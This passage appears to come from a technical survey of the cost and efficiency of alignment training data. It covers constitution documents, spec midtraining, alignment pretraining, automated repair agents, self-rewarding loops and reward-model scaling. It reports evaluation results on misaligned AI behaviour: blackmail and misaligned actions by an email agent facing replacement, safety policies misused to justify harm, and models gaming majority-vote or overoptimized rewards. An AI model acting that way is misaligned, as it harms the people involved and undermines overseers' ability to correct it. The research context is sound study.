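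Training on a large set of these documents and stories, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat data, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the corpus reached 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to earlier document sets had reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

The experiments on documents and advice aren't directly comparable. The advice experiment trained the finished Claude Sonnet 4, while the document experiment trained a base model whose only other safety training was whatever the chat data contained. The tests also differed, since the 65% and 19% are for blackmail alone. These differences may account for some of the apparent gap in efficiency, with documents looking about a hundred times less efficient than advice, which needed only 3 million tokens to reach 1%. Documents are better understood as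 preparation for later training. In a smaller Claude model, their benefit lasted through RL on prompts about harmful requests, and adding good demonstrations to the documents helped further.

The format of the text also matters. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers, the model remembered the constitution less accurately. They suggest that a base model has already learned to pick up facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up. Even the models trained on documents gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

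### How many examples documents can replace

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations such documents save. A model spec is a developer's written description of intended behaviour, like Claude's constitution, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In their simplest experiment, they trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by loyalty to American products. They then trained both models on identical chats with lines such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". The first model came to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics, so the documents determined what each model learned from the same chats.

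A further test used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models in scenarios where an email agent learns it may be replaced. Training on documents and then demonstrations cut the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Training only on demonstrations that included the model's step-by-step reasoning cut it to 48% and 14%, respectively.

Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for a similar result. To find the saving in total tokens, we also have to count the documents. If k is the saving factor, the documents can replace at most 80,000 − 80,000/k demonstrations within the tested range. They save tokens overall only if the average demonstration is longer than

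41,000,000 / (80,000 − 80,000/k)

| Model and demonstrations | Saving factor k | Most demonstrations saved | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40 | 78,000 | 526 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 60 | 78,667 | 521 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 10 | 72,000 | 569 tokens |

A single-turn chat answer is often around 500 tokens long, so midtraining hardly reduces the total amount of text when a model writes both the documents and the demonstrations. At smaller scales, it increases the total. Replacing 10,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens each saves 5 million tokens but requires 41 million tokens of midtraining documents.

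The cost comparison is very different if people write the demonstrations. At $14 each, 78,000 of them would cost $1.1 million, compared with about $600 for 41 million tokens of documents at $15 per million. A developer can also reuse the documents each time it trains a new model. However, the scaling curves come from a single training run per setting. With reasoning in the demonstrations, Qwen3 eventually did about as well without documents, though by then both versions scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish them.

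The documents work better when they explain the rules. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules: one gave only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one added many detailed subrules instead of reasons. After training on the bare rules, Qwen2.5 misused its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. The rate fell to 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons. This fits the result with Claude Sonnet 4, where explaining a refusal worked better than just showing one.

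### Alignment pretraining

Developers can also add synthetic documents much earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AIs behaving well under pressure. They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to an AI with its own goals. On questions drawn from articles, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Removing most text about AI from the training data, without adding documents, reduced the rate only to 31%.

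The drop to 9% came from training close to the test, since the researchers had written about 2,800 documents showing good behaviour for each of those questions. The 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks are a fairer measure, because the researchers wrote no documents for them. On these the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the effect extended to new questions, though in the same two-choice format. After SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

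Each full run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost $40,000 at an illustrative $2 an hour. Most of that computing time was unnecessary. Adding 500 million tokens of documents at the end of base training, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout pretraining. At the same speed, training on these one billion tokens would take about 36 processor-hours and cost about $73. Writing the documents would cost more, about $500 at $1 per million tokens.

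The documents also lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the runs, so some of that drop may be due to chance. Their models were also too small for realistic agent tests like the blackmail scenario.

### When later training points the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) gives reason for caution. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the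 model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens because they were the only examples that distinguished the two motives, and they all favoured price. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

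The documents were also a weak substitute for missing demonstrations. When the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved less, from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the documents' effect seems to come from the worked examples in them.

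RL weakened the effect too. In another Gemma model, documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by RL without visible reasoning. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, because their RL rewarded much the same behaviour as their documents described, whereas the reward in the dispatcher experiment fitted both motives. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also tested the approach. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

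The dispatcher world is simple, most of its results come from single runs, and laboratories may have better training methods than the public ones. Still, a developer who pays for documents should search the later training data for examples that contradict them, because a few such examples could undo the benefit.

### The 2,400-example result

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much larger saving. Claude agents looked for ways to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, received a score and tried again. In most of the experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired small open models. In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8 and could change only the training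 data.

The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The best dataset for Opus 4.8 had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score. For example, a model that starts at 0.60 out of 1 would close 65% of the gap by reaching 0.86. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. In its announcement, Anthropic called training on the small dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

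That ratio compares fixing ten failures with Anthropic's production training, which has to cover far more. If the ratio counts examples, it implies that production training used about 36 million of them. Chen and colleagues say that their finding does not directly apply to overall alignment. They compare their 2,400 examples with two published pipelines, Tülu 3, which used roughly 300,000 preference pairs (about 125 times as many), and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which used over 1.4 million (about 580 times as many). The 2,400 examples also built on some supervised training on alignment data that the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had.

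Datasets for fixing narrow failures are usually small. In the experiments on open models, the typical dataset ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For most failures, the better methods did not use more data than the worse ones.

The 65% is probably a little too high as well. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the researchers reported the best one's score on the same automated audit that had guided the search. If 50 equally good solutions each had a random error of two points, the best score would be 4.5 points too high on average. The solutions were not equally good, so the real bias is likely to be smaller, and a fresh test would remove it. In one of the small-model experiments, the search overfitted badly. An agent that optimised a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) closed 71% of the gap on that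 test, 2% on a second test and −12% on a third. The Opus search was less likely to overfit because its audit covered all ten failures and rejected solutions that caused needless refusals.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repair would survive extensive RL on other tasks. This matters a lot for a model like Opus 4.8, because the early version had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. The results from the dispatcher world are a reason not to assume the repair would last.

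### The cost of finding the data

The 2,400 examples came from simple templates and public datasets. Even if a model had written all of them at 500 tokens each, they would have cost $18 at $15 per million tokens. Nearly all the expense went into finding which examples to use. If the other 50 or so attempts were of similar size, counting their examples would reduce the ratio from 15,000 to about 300.

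Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour to propose methods, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. Sixty hours of one agent's time therefore comes to $240, but this excludes the cost of training and auditing a frontier model more than 50 times, which they do not report. Their searches on two large open models used twelve agents, each with eight H100 processors, for seven days.

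| One seven-day search | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 2,016 agent-hours at $4 | $8,064 |
| Processors for training | 16,128 hours at an illustrative $2 | $32,256 |
| Total, before the cost of scoring | | $40,320 |

A search this expensive makes sense if the resulting recipe works on many models. With search cost S, data and training cost d, and m models that can use the recipe, the cost per model is

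S / m + d

If a search costs $40,000 and data and training cost $100 per model, the cost per model is $40,100 when the search is used for one model and $4,100 when it is used for ten. A developer can also search on a small model and apply the result to a larger one. The methods Chen and colleagues found this way still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

However, a recipe that works on one model does not always work on another. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, generates about 2,200 test prompts around it, and tries 30 combinations of data and training settings. On an outside test of flattery, it reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's failure rate from 68% to 42%. But when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on a random mix of the data with settings chosen for Qwen, Llama's score on a knowledge benchmark fell from 46%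 to 12%. To avoid this, the agent had to use general material for 85% of Llama's training data, leaving 15% to correct the bad behaviour. Training Qwen on a public dataset against flattery made it worse. Developers should therefore plan at least a short search for suitable data and settings on each new model, even with a published recipe.

### Whose text the model learns from

Although all these methods use cheap data, only some of them use the model's own writing.

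| Training text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Advice for Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Constitution documents and stories | Claude models, for base models of the same family |
| Model Spec Midtraining documents | A language model that the researchers' post does not name |
| Alignment pretraining documents | Six other models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Automated repairs of small models | The model under repair, in 74% of methods, usually with templates and public data |
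| Automated repair of Opus 4.8 | Templates and public datasets |

The advice data is the clearest case of a model improving from its own text. It worked because Sonnet 4 wrote better answers with the constitution in its context than without it. Text from another model can add knowledge that the model being trained lacks, but it can also pass on hidden traits, which a later section covers.

Chen and colleagues' rules for the small models banned text from any larger model, so the agents had to find other ways to make self-generated data useful. A common one was self-distillation. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Let x be the plain question, x′ the same question with the user's pressure added, and y the answer that the model in training writes to x′. One version that the agents recorded in their survey of methods minimises

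Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x′, y_1 … y_(t−1)) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) )

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that sees only the plain question. At every token, training moves the model's predictions when it is under pressure towards the copy's predictions without that pressure. SFT learns only from the token that appears at each position, while this method compares the probabilities of every possible token, so it gets more information from the same text.

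The difference was large in a test on flattery with the two-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B. With plain SFT, the agents closed 6.0% of the safety gap when they had to copy answers from public datasets, and 4.5% when they could build any data they liked, including the model's own text. With self-distillation and free choice of data, they closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, they closed 26.4%, mostly by also adjusting the frozen copy's internal activations to make it less inclined to flatter. Each figure comes from one search on one small model, so the gap between 4.5% and 6.0% may be due to chance. The jump to 18.7% is less likely to be, and it came from changing how the model trained rather than from buying or writing more data.

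## Models that grade their own answers

A model can also try to improve by grading several of its own answers to each prompt, training itself to prefer the best over the worst, and repeating the process. This needs no human labels after the start, so the only running cost is computing. In most experiments, the first round or two bring most of the gain, and training for too long can undo it.

### Self-rewarding and its successors

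Yuan and colleagues started with the base model Llama 2 70B and 3,200 human-written answers from the public Open Assistant dataset. They added 1,630 examples of grading. To make these, they had a fine-tuned model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the gradings that matched the human ranking. The first round of training was supervised fine-tuning on both sets, so only the second and third rounds used self-graded data.

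In those rounds the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a DPO pair.

| Round | New training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human answers and grading examples | 9.94% | 78.7% |
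| 2 | 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% |

Training on 1,630 examples based on human rankings raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then added only three points, without any new grading examples.

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and the answers grew 2.3 times longer between the first and third rounds, which probably raised those rates. Yuan and colleagues judged answers to 50 prompts themselves and saw the same trend. Their loop also relied on two outside models. A Llama 2 chat model wrote the prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop training.

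*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a version that also trains the model to grade better. The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and ran four rounds, each with 5,000 prompts, seven answers per prompt and 11 gradings per answer. In the first two rounds, they also took the answer whose scores varied most and had the model compare pairs of its gradings of that answer to decide which followed the scoring rules better. The best and worst gradings formed another DPO pair. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without the training in grading, it reached 35.5%.

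To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the preferred one and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the rejected one. With this rule, answers were only 3% longer after four rounds than before the first.

All this grading costs more than one might expect. Each round needs 5,000 × 7 × 11 = 385,000 gradings. At $0.0003 each, the price of one vote from Banerjee and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge, that is about $115. Comparing every pair of 11 gradings in both orders adds up to 550,000 comparisons, or another $165. The total is 5.6 cents per prompt, which is less than a 36-cent human label but more than a one-cent synthetic pair. (An eight-billion-parameter model would be cheaper to run.)

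### The gap between generating and verifying

The main objection to such a loop, which also applies to critique and revision, is that a model cannot learn from itself what it does not know. The usual reply is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, checking a finished sudoku is faster than solving it, which requires a search. A model that can recognise its better answers can train itself to give them more often.

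Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this reply into something measurable. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers that model f writes, and let s(x, y) be the score the model gives its own answer y to prompt x. Filtering by that score produces a new distribution of answers:

f_s(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(s(x, y))

In the simplest case, w is 1 for answers that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The generation–verification gap is the gain in true quality from filtering:

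gap = J(f_s) − J(f)

If training reproduces the filtered answers to within an error ε, the new model improves by at least gap − ε. Since J measures true quality, a developer can't calculate the gap from the model's own scores and needs some outside judgement.

Suppose that a model writes four answers to the headache question, and that a doctor would give them 9, 6, 5 and 4 points out of 10. The average is 6. The model picks the best answer with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Those three average 5, so the expected quality of its pick is 9p + 5(1 − p), and

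gap = 9p + 5(1 − p) − 6 = 4 · (p − 0.25)

| How often the grader picks the best answer | Expected quality of the pick | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.0 | 0 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 7.8 | 1.8 |

At 25% the grader does no better than chance, and the round adds nothing. A grader that reliably preferred a long, bad answer would make the gap negative. The 4 in the formula is the difference between the best answer and the average of the others, so a good grader also becomes less useful as the answers grow alike. If later answers deserve 7.5, 7, 7 and 6.5, the 70% grader gains only 0.3 points. (DPO can gain more than the gap, because it also learns from the rejected answer.)

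Song and colleagues measured the gap on several tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement changed that by less than one point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudokus, the same model solved 8.8%, and the same filtering would have raised this to 25.8%. Smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing on sudoku, presumably because they couldn't reason carefully enough even to check a solution.

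Self-checking can also work in some RL. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, with each model checking its own solutions. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that passed them, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept improving.

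### How many rounds help

In Song and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared self-grading with true answers on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. They trained Gemma 3 4B with DPO on puzzles about two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight.

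| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-graded round | 40.7% |
| Two self-graded rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-graded rounds | 44.1% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% |

The three self-graded rounds added 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain came only with the best of four settings for how confident the model had to be in a grade. With the other three settings, the third round made the model worse.

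Gains also depend on model size and task. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma hardly improved, from 7.8% to 8.4% at best. The 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% when it also criticized and revised its own answers, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. But when Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a broader set of problems, including proofs and science questions, its score rose by only 1.6 points on one mathematics benchmark and fell by 0.2 on another. They suspect that the model could not tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model grade each step of a solution.

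More rounds of training can also make a model worse. *Better, Faster* (2026) extended self-training on medical exam questions from three rounds to five. Two older methods improved and then declined, possibly because they collected too many easy examples. A newer method that collected more hard examples kept improving, but by less each round.

The compute needed is roughly proportional to the number of answers per prompt times the number of gradings per answer. Qi and colleagues found that extra gradings usually improved accuracy with less compute than extra answers did.

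### What stops progress

The clearest failures come from RL that treats the model's most common answer to a problem as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that matched the majority. RL samples many answers anyway, so the labels required no extra sampling. At first the model improved as fast as one trained on true answers. On a hard set of 17,398 problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. It ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns a perfect reward because all the answers agree.

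He and colleagues worked out why errors reinforce themselves. If the majority answer has probability p, the ideal update under the RL objective from the first section changes it to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Rewarding the majority answer multiplies its odds by e^(1/β), whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 30%, and various others 30%. With β at 1, the wrong answer rises to 64% after one full update, 83% after two and 93% after three, while the right one falls to 3%. Real training steps are smaller but go in the same direction. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its answers to 22 of them stayed right or stayed wrong, and it became more confident in them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a related scheme that rewards each answer by its log-probability, so it also favours answers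 that are already likely.

As a model trained on its own answers grows more confident, its answers become less varied. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of k answers was correct. Self-training raised this rate for small k but lowered it for large k, so the model had lost some rare correct answers that a later round would need. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that accurate labels don't prevent this loss, because a model can fit the self-made data almost perfectly without ever giving the kinds of answer that are rare in it. New questions may not help either. In *R-Diverse* (2026), models that wrote their own practice questions kept testing the same reasoning skills in different words.

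Self-grading also fails when a model gives most answers full marks, because it then can't rank them. In Song and colleagues' ten-point tests, every model's most common grade was 10. Rewards based on a model's confidence can distort its answers. According to He and colleagues, rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average certainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

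He et al. tuned five such rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable setting lasted about 1,000 steps before the model collapsed. Models trained on 128 or fewer problems did not collapse within 600 steps, but those trained on 512 or more always did. With few problems, the model soon settles on an answer to each, and the reward stops changing the model.

### How much outside data restores progress

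Fairly small amounts of outside data have helped.

| Outside data | Amount | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers to decide when to stop (Shafayat and colleagues) | About 174 problems | Collapse | Close to peak accuracy |
| True answers in a final round (Qi and colleagues) | One round | 44.1% | 53.2% |
| Questions with answers (Yu and colleagues) | About 2,300 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Questions with answers (Yu and colleagues) | About 11,600 | 53.7 | 56.7 |

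The 53.2% came from one self-graded round followed by one with true answers. The order seems to matter. In a two-stage version with harder puzzles in the second stage, Qi and colleagues reached 53.3% both with true answers throughout and with self-grading first and true answers second. The reverse order reached 48.0% at best. A developer may therefore be able to reserve true answers for the last stage, though this result comes from one kind of puzzle and one small model.

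The last two rows come from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). One copy of Qwen3 8B wrote questions and another answered them. The question writer received the highest reward for questions that the other copy got right half the time. Yu and colleagues showed the writer up to five examples from a public dataset of 232,000, and trained the answering copy on some of them too. With 5% of the dataset, the 8B model's average score slightly exceeded the 56.0 of a model trained on all of it. The four-billion-parameter version scored 50.7, against 54.3 with the full dataset. A similar system, which drew its questions from a large collection of documents instead of using labels, scored 55.4 with the 8B model.

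Using outside answers only to decide when to stop is by far the cheapest option. At $14 per expert answer, 174 answers would cost about $2,400 and 11,600 would cost about $162,000. Two other remedies in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments needed no outside data. The collapse came later when the model trained on the third of the problems where its answers agreed most. Taking all the labels from the starting model, instead of updating them during training, kept training stable with about the same accuracy, so updating them had added little.

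A different judge helps if it is better than the model at the task. Song and colleagues found a larger gap when a stronger model did the checking. But in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the self-graded model scored 39.4%, slightly above the 38.8% for a similar method that used an outside reward model trained on human and GPT-4 data. An outside judge from a related model family may also share the model's biases.

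### When to run the loop and when to stop

Self-grading makes most sense when the model already gives good answers some of the time and outside judgements are expensive. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used it for SeaLLMs, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. ChatGPT's tokenizer splits Burmese into about 17 times as many tokens as the same text in English, so labels from an OpenAI model would have cost up to 17 times as much as for English. They had their own model compare pairs of its answers in both orders and dropped the pairs where the two results differed. Self-grading is a poor choice for fixing factual gaps, and a program is a better grader when it can check the answers.

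A developer can measure the gap before paying for a round. The model writes four answers to each of 200 prompts and picks the one it rates highest, and people then pick the best of the same four. This takes people at least three comparisons per prompt, which costs at least $216 at 36 cents per comparison. Agreement on 40% of prompts would be clearly above the 25% expected by chance. Agreement on 30% would be within the margin of error, and the round would probably not be worth running.

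After each round, it helps to have people compare the new model's answers with the previous model's on fresh prompts. Two hundred comparisons cost $72 and have a margin of error of about seven points, so a win rate below 57% may mean the round added nothing. At that point, it makes sense to stop or bring in outside data. Answers that grow less varied or steadily longer are reasons to stop earlier, even if the scores the model gives itself are still rising. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, the self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed.

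These checks matter even more for safety training, where there is little evidence. Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation, and most later experiments tested models on mathematics and puzzles, which have known answers.

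## When a reward model is worth training

RL produces new answers at every step and needs a score for each one. Paying people to score them all would cost far too much, and an LLM judge costs money every time it grades an answer. A reward model trained on a fixed set of labels can score any number of new answers at almost no cost per answer. But the developer has to pay for the labels first, and the scores become less trustworthy the more strongly training optimizes for them.

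### The price of a score

Consider an RL run with 100,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, which makes 1.6 million answers.

| Who scores the answers | Cost of 1.6 million scores |
|---|---|
| People, at $1.30 each | $2.1 million |
| People, at 36 cents each | $576,000 |
| LLM judge, 32 votes | $16,000 |
| LLM judge, one vote | $500 |
| Reward model with eight billion parameters | $24 |

The judge in the table is the one Banerjee and colleagues used. The last row uses their price for an eight-billion-parameter model, five cents per million input tokens, and an assumed total of 300 tokens for each prompt and answer. The reward model is so cheap because it generates no text.

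If its labels and training cost F, and a score costs c_j from the judge and c_r from the reward model, the reward model becomes the cheaper option after this many scores:

F / (c_j − c_r)

| Labels for the reward model | Cost | Break-even against one vote | Break-even against 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 from people at 36 cents | $7,200 | 24 million scores | 725,000 scores |
| 20,000 from the 32-vote judge | $200 | 680,000 scores | 20,000 scores |

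A reward model trained on human labels would need 15 runs of this size to recover its cost compared with a single-vote judge. Price alone is therefore a weak reason to train such a model. A better reason is that human labels may lack some of the judge's biases.

A reward model can also be worth training when the judge is expensive. At an illustrative $15 per million output tokens, a single vote from a frontier model costs about 0.6 cents for the same length of output, and the run costs $9,300. Having that model label 20,000 pairs costs under $120. A reward model trained on those labels can score the 1.6 million answers for another $24, though it will make some mistakes that the frontier model would not.

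The judge prices are for comparing two answers, whereas RL needs a score for each. One solution is to compare every new answer with a few anchor answers. In *RRC* (2026), accuracy rose with more anchors and more votes, with diminishing returns. Eight anchors already gave substantial gains, but eight comparisons per answer, with one vote each, would raise the cost from $500 to about $4,000.

### How many labels a reward model needs

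The best-known estimate of the minimum comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons. They used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label the comparisons, so they could measure "true" reward as often as they liked.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Guessing gives an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693, under the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave 0.684, so the models were short of data rather than training steps. Larger reward models needed almost as many comparisons to beat guessing, though Gao and colleagues mention that some of their internal results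 disagreed.

Those reward models started from GPT-3 models, and the threshold may not apply to newer ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, started from Qwen3 base models and used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then had each reward model pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true reward it reached. The results followed a smooth curve with no obvious step at 2,000:

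highest gain = a + b · √(ln M)

Here M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two curves fit almost equally well. With either formula, each tenfold increase in labels gives a similar improvement.

| Comparisons | Cost at 36 cents | √(ln M) | Added gain |
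|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $216 | 2.53 | |
| 6,000 | $2,160 | 2.95 | 0.42 b |
| 60,000 | $21,600 | 3.32 | 0.37 b |
| 600,000 | $216,000 | 3.65 | 0.33 b |

The last step costs a hundred times as much as the first but adds less. The last row also goes beyond the tested range. Aouad and colleagues found the same diminishing returns when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

The low end of the curve is less informative than it looks because the curve mixes the effect of more labels with the effects of more varied prompts and longer training. Each training step used 600 comparisons drawn from two prompts, so the smallest reward model was trained on two prompts for one step.

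Better pairs can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 labels that each marked the best of 16 answers gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels on ordinary pairs. Generating the extra 16,000 or so answers would cost about 26 cents, at 200 tokens each and Banerjee and colleagues' price. But the saving applies only if a machine picks the best answers, as an existing reward model did in this experiment. A person needs at least 15 comparisons to find the best of 16, so 2,048 such labels could take over 30,000.

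### Small careful datasets and huge ones

Some widely used human datasets are small but carefully labelled. *HelpSteer2* has 10,679 prompts with two answers each, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), and its successor HelpSteer3 has about 18,000 comparisons. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024) define every point on a scale from 0 to 4. For example, an answer that scores 3 for correctness may leave out a little information but must contain nothing misleading.

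While building *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues measured how much such care helps. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks and added data that people had checked in one of three ways.

| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No added data | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 |
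| Also search engines, code execution and other tools | 74.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from the plainest labels could be due to chance, since the three batches of data differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much harder to explain by chance. In a related test, filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

Adding 12 million unchecked public pairs did not improve the starting model, while adding checked data kept improving it. In an early version of the project, 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the full set, were enough to train an eight-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

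Very large sets of free labels can still help as a first stage of training. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using users' votes as labels. As the data grew, the models became steadily better at catching answers with planted errors or off-topic content. Mainly the larger models improved on questions with a definite right answer, and more data did not help models of any size on matters of taste. It then fine-tuned the models on human preference sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The forum training helped most when preference data was scarce, with some scores rising by more than 10%.

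The source of the votes mattered a good deal. With 800,000 pairs from each forum, a reward model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Reddit votes also did badly in the equal-budget experiment, but there the language model was trained to imitate the comments too. A reward model only learns to rank them, so forum data that makes poor demonstrations may still be useful for training one.

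### Better benchmark scores and better trained models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between that accuracy and the quality of the resulting language model. The size of the gap depends on how the developer uses the reward model's scores.

Benchmarks predict well how a reward model will perform in best-of-n selection, where it picks one of n finished answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test with 1,865 prompts, most of which offer one right answer and three wrong ones. They then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

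The benchmark was much less useful for predicting RL results. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. Low-scoring reward models gave worse results, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some top-scoring reward models did badly. These had started from a different model family branch than the language model being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model itself.

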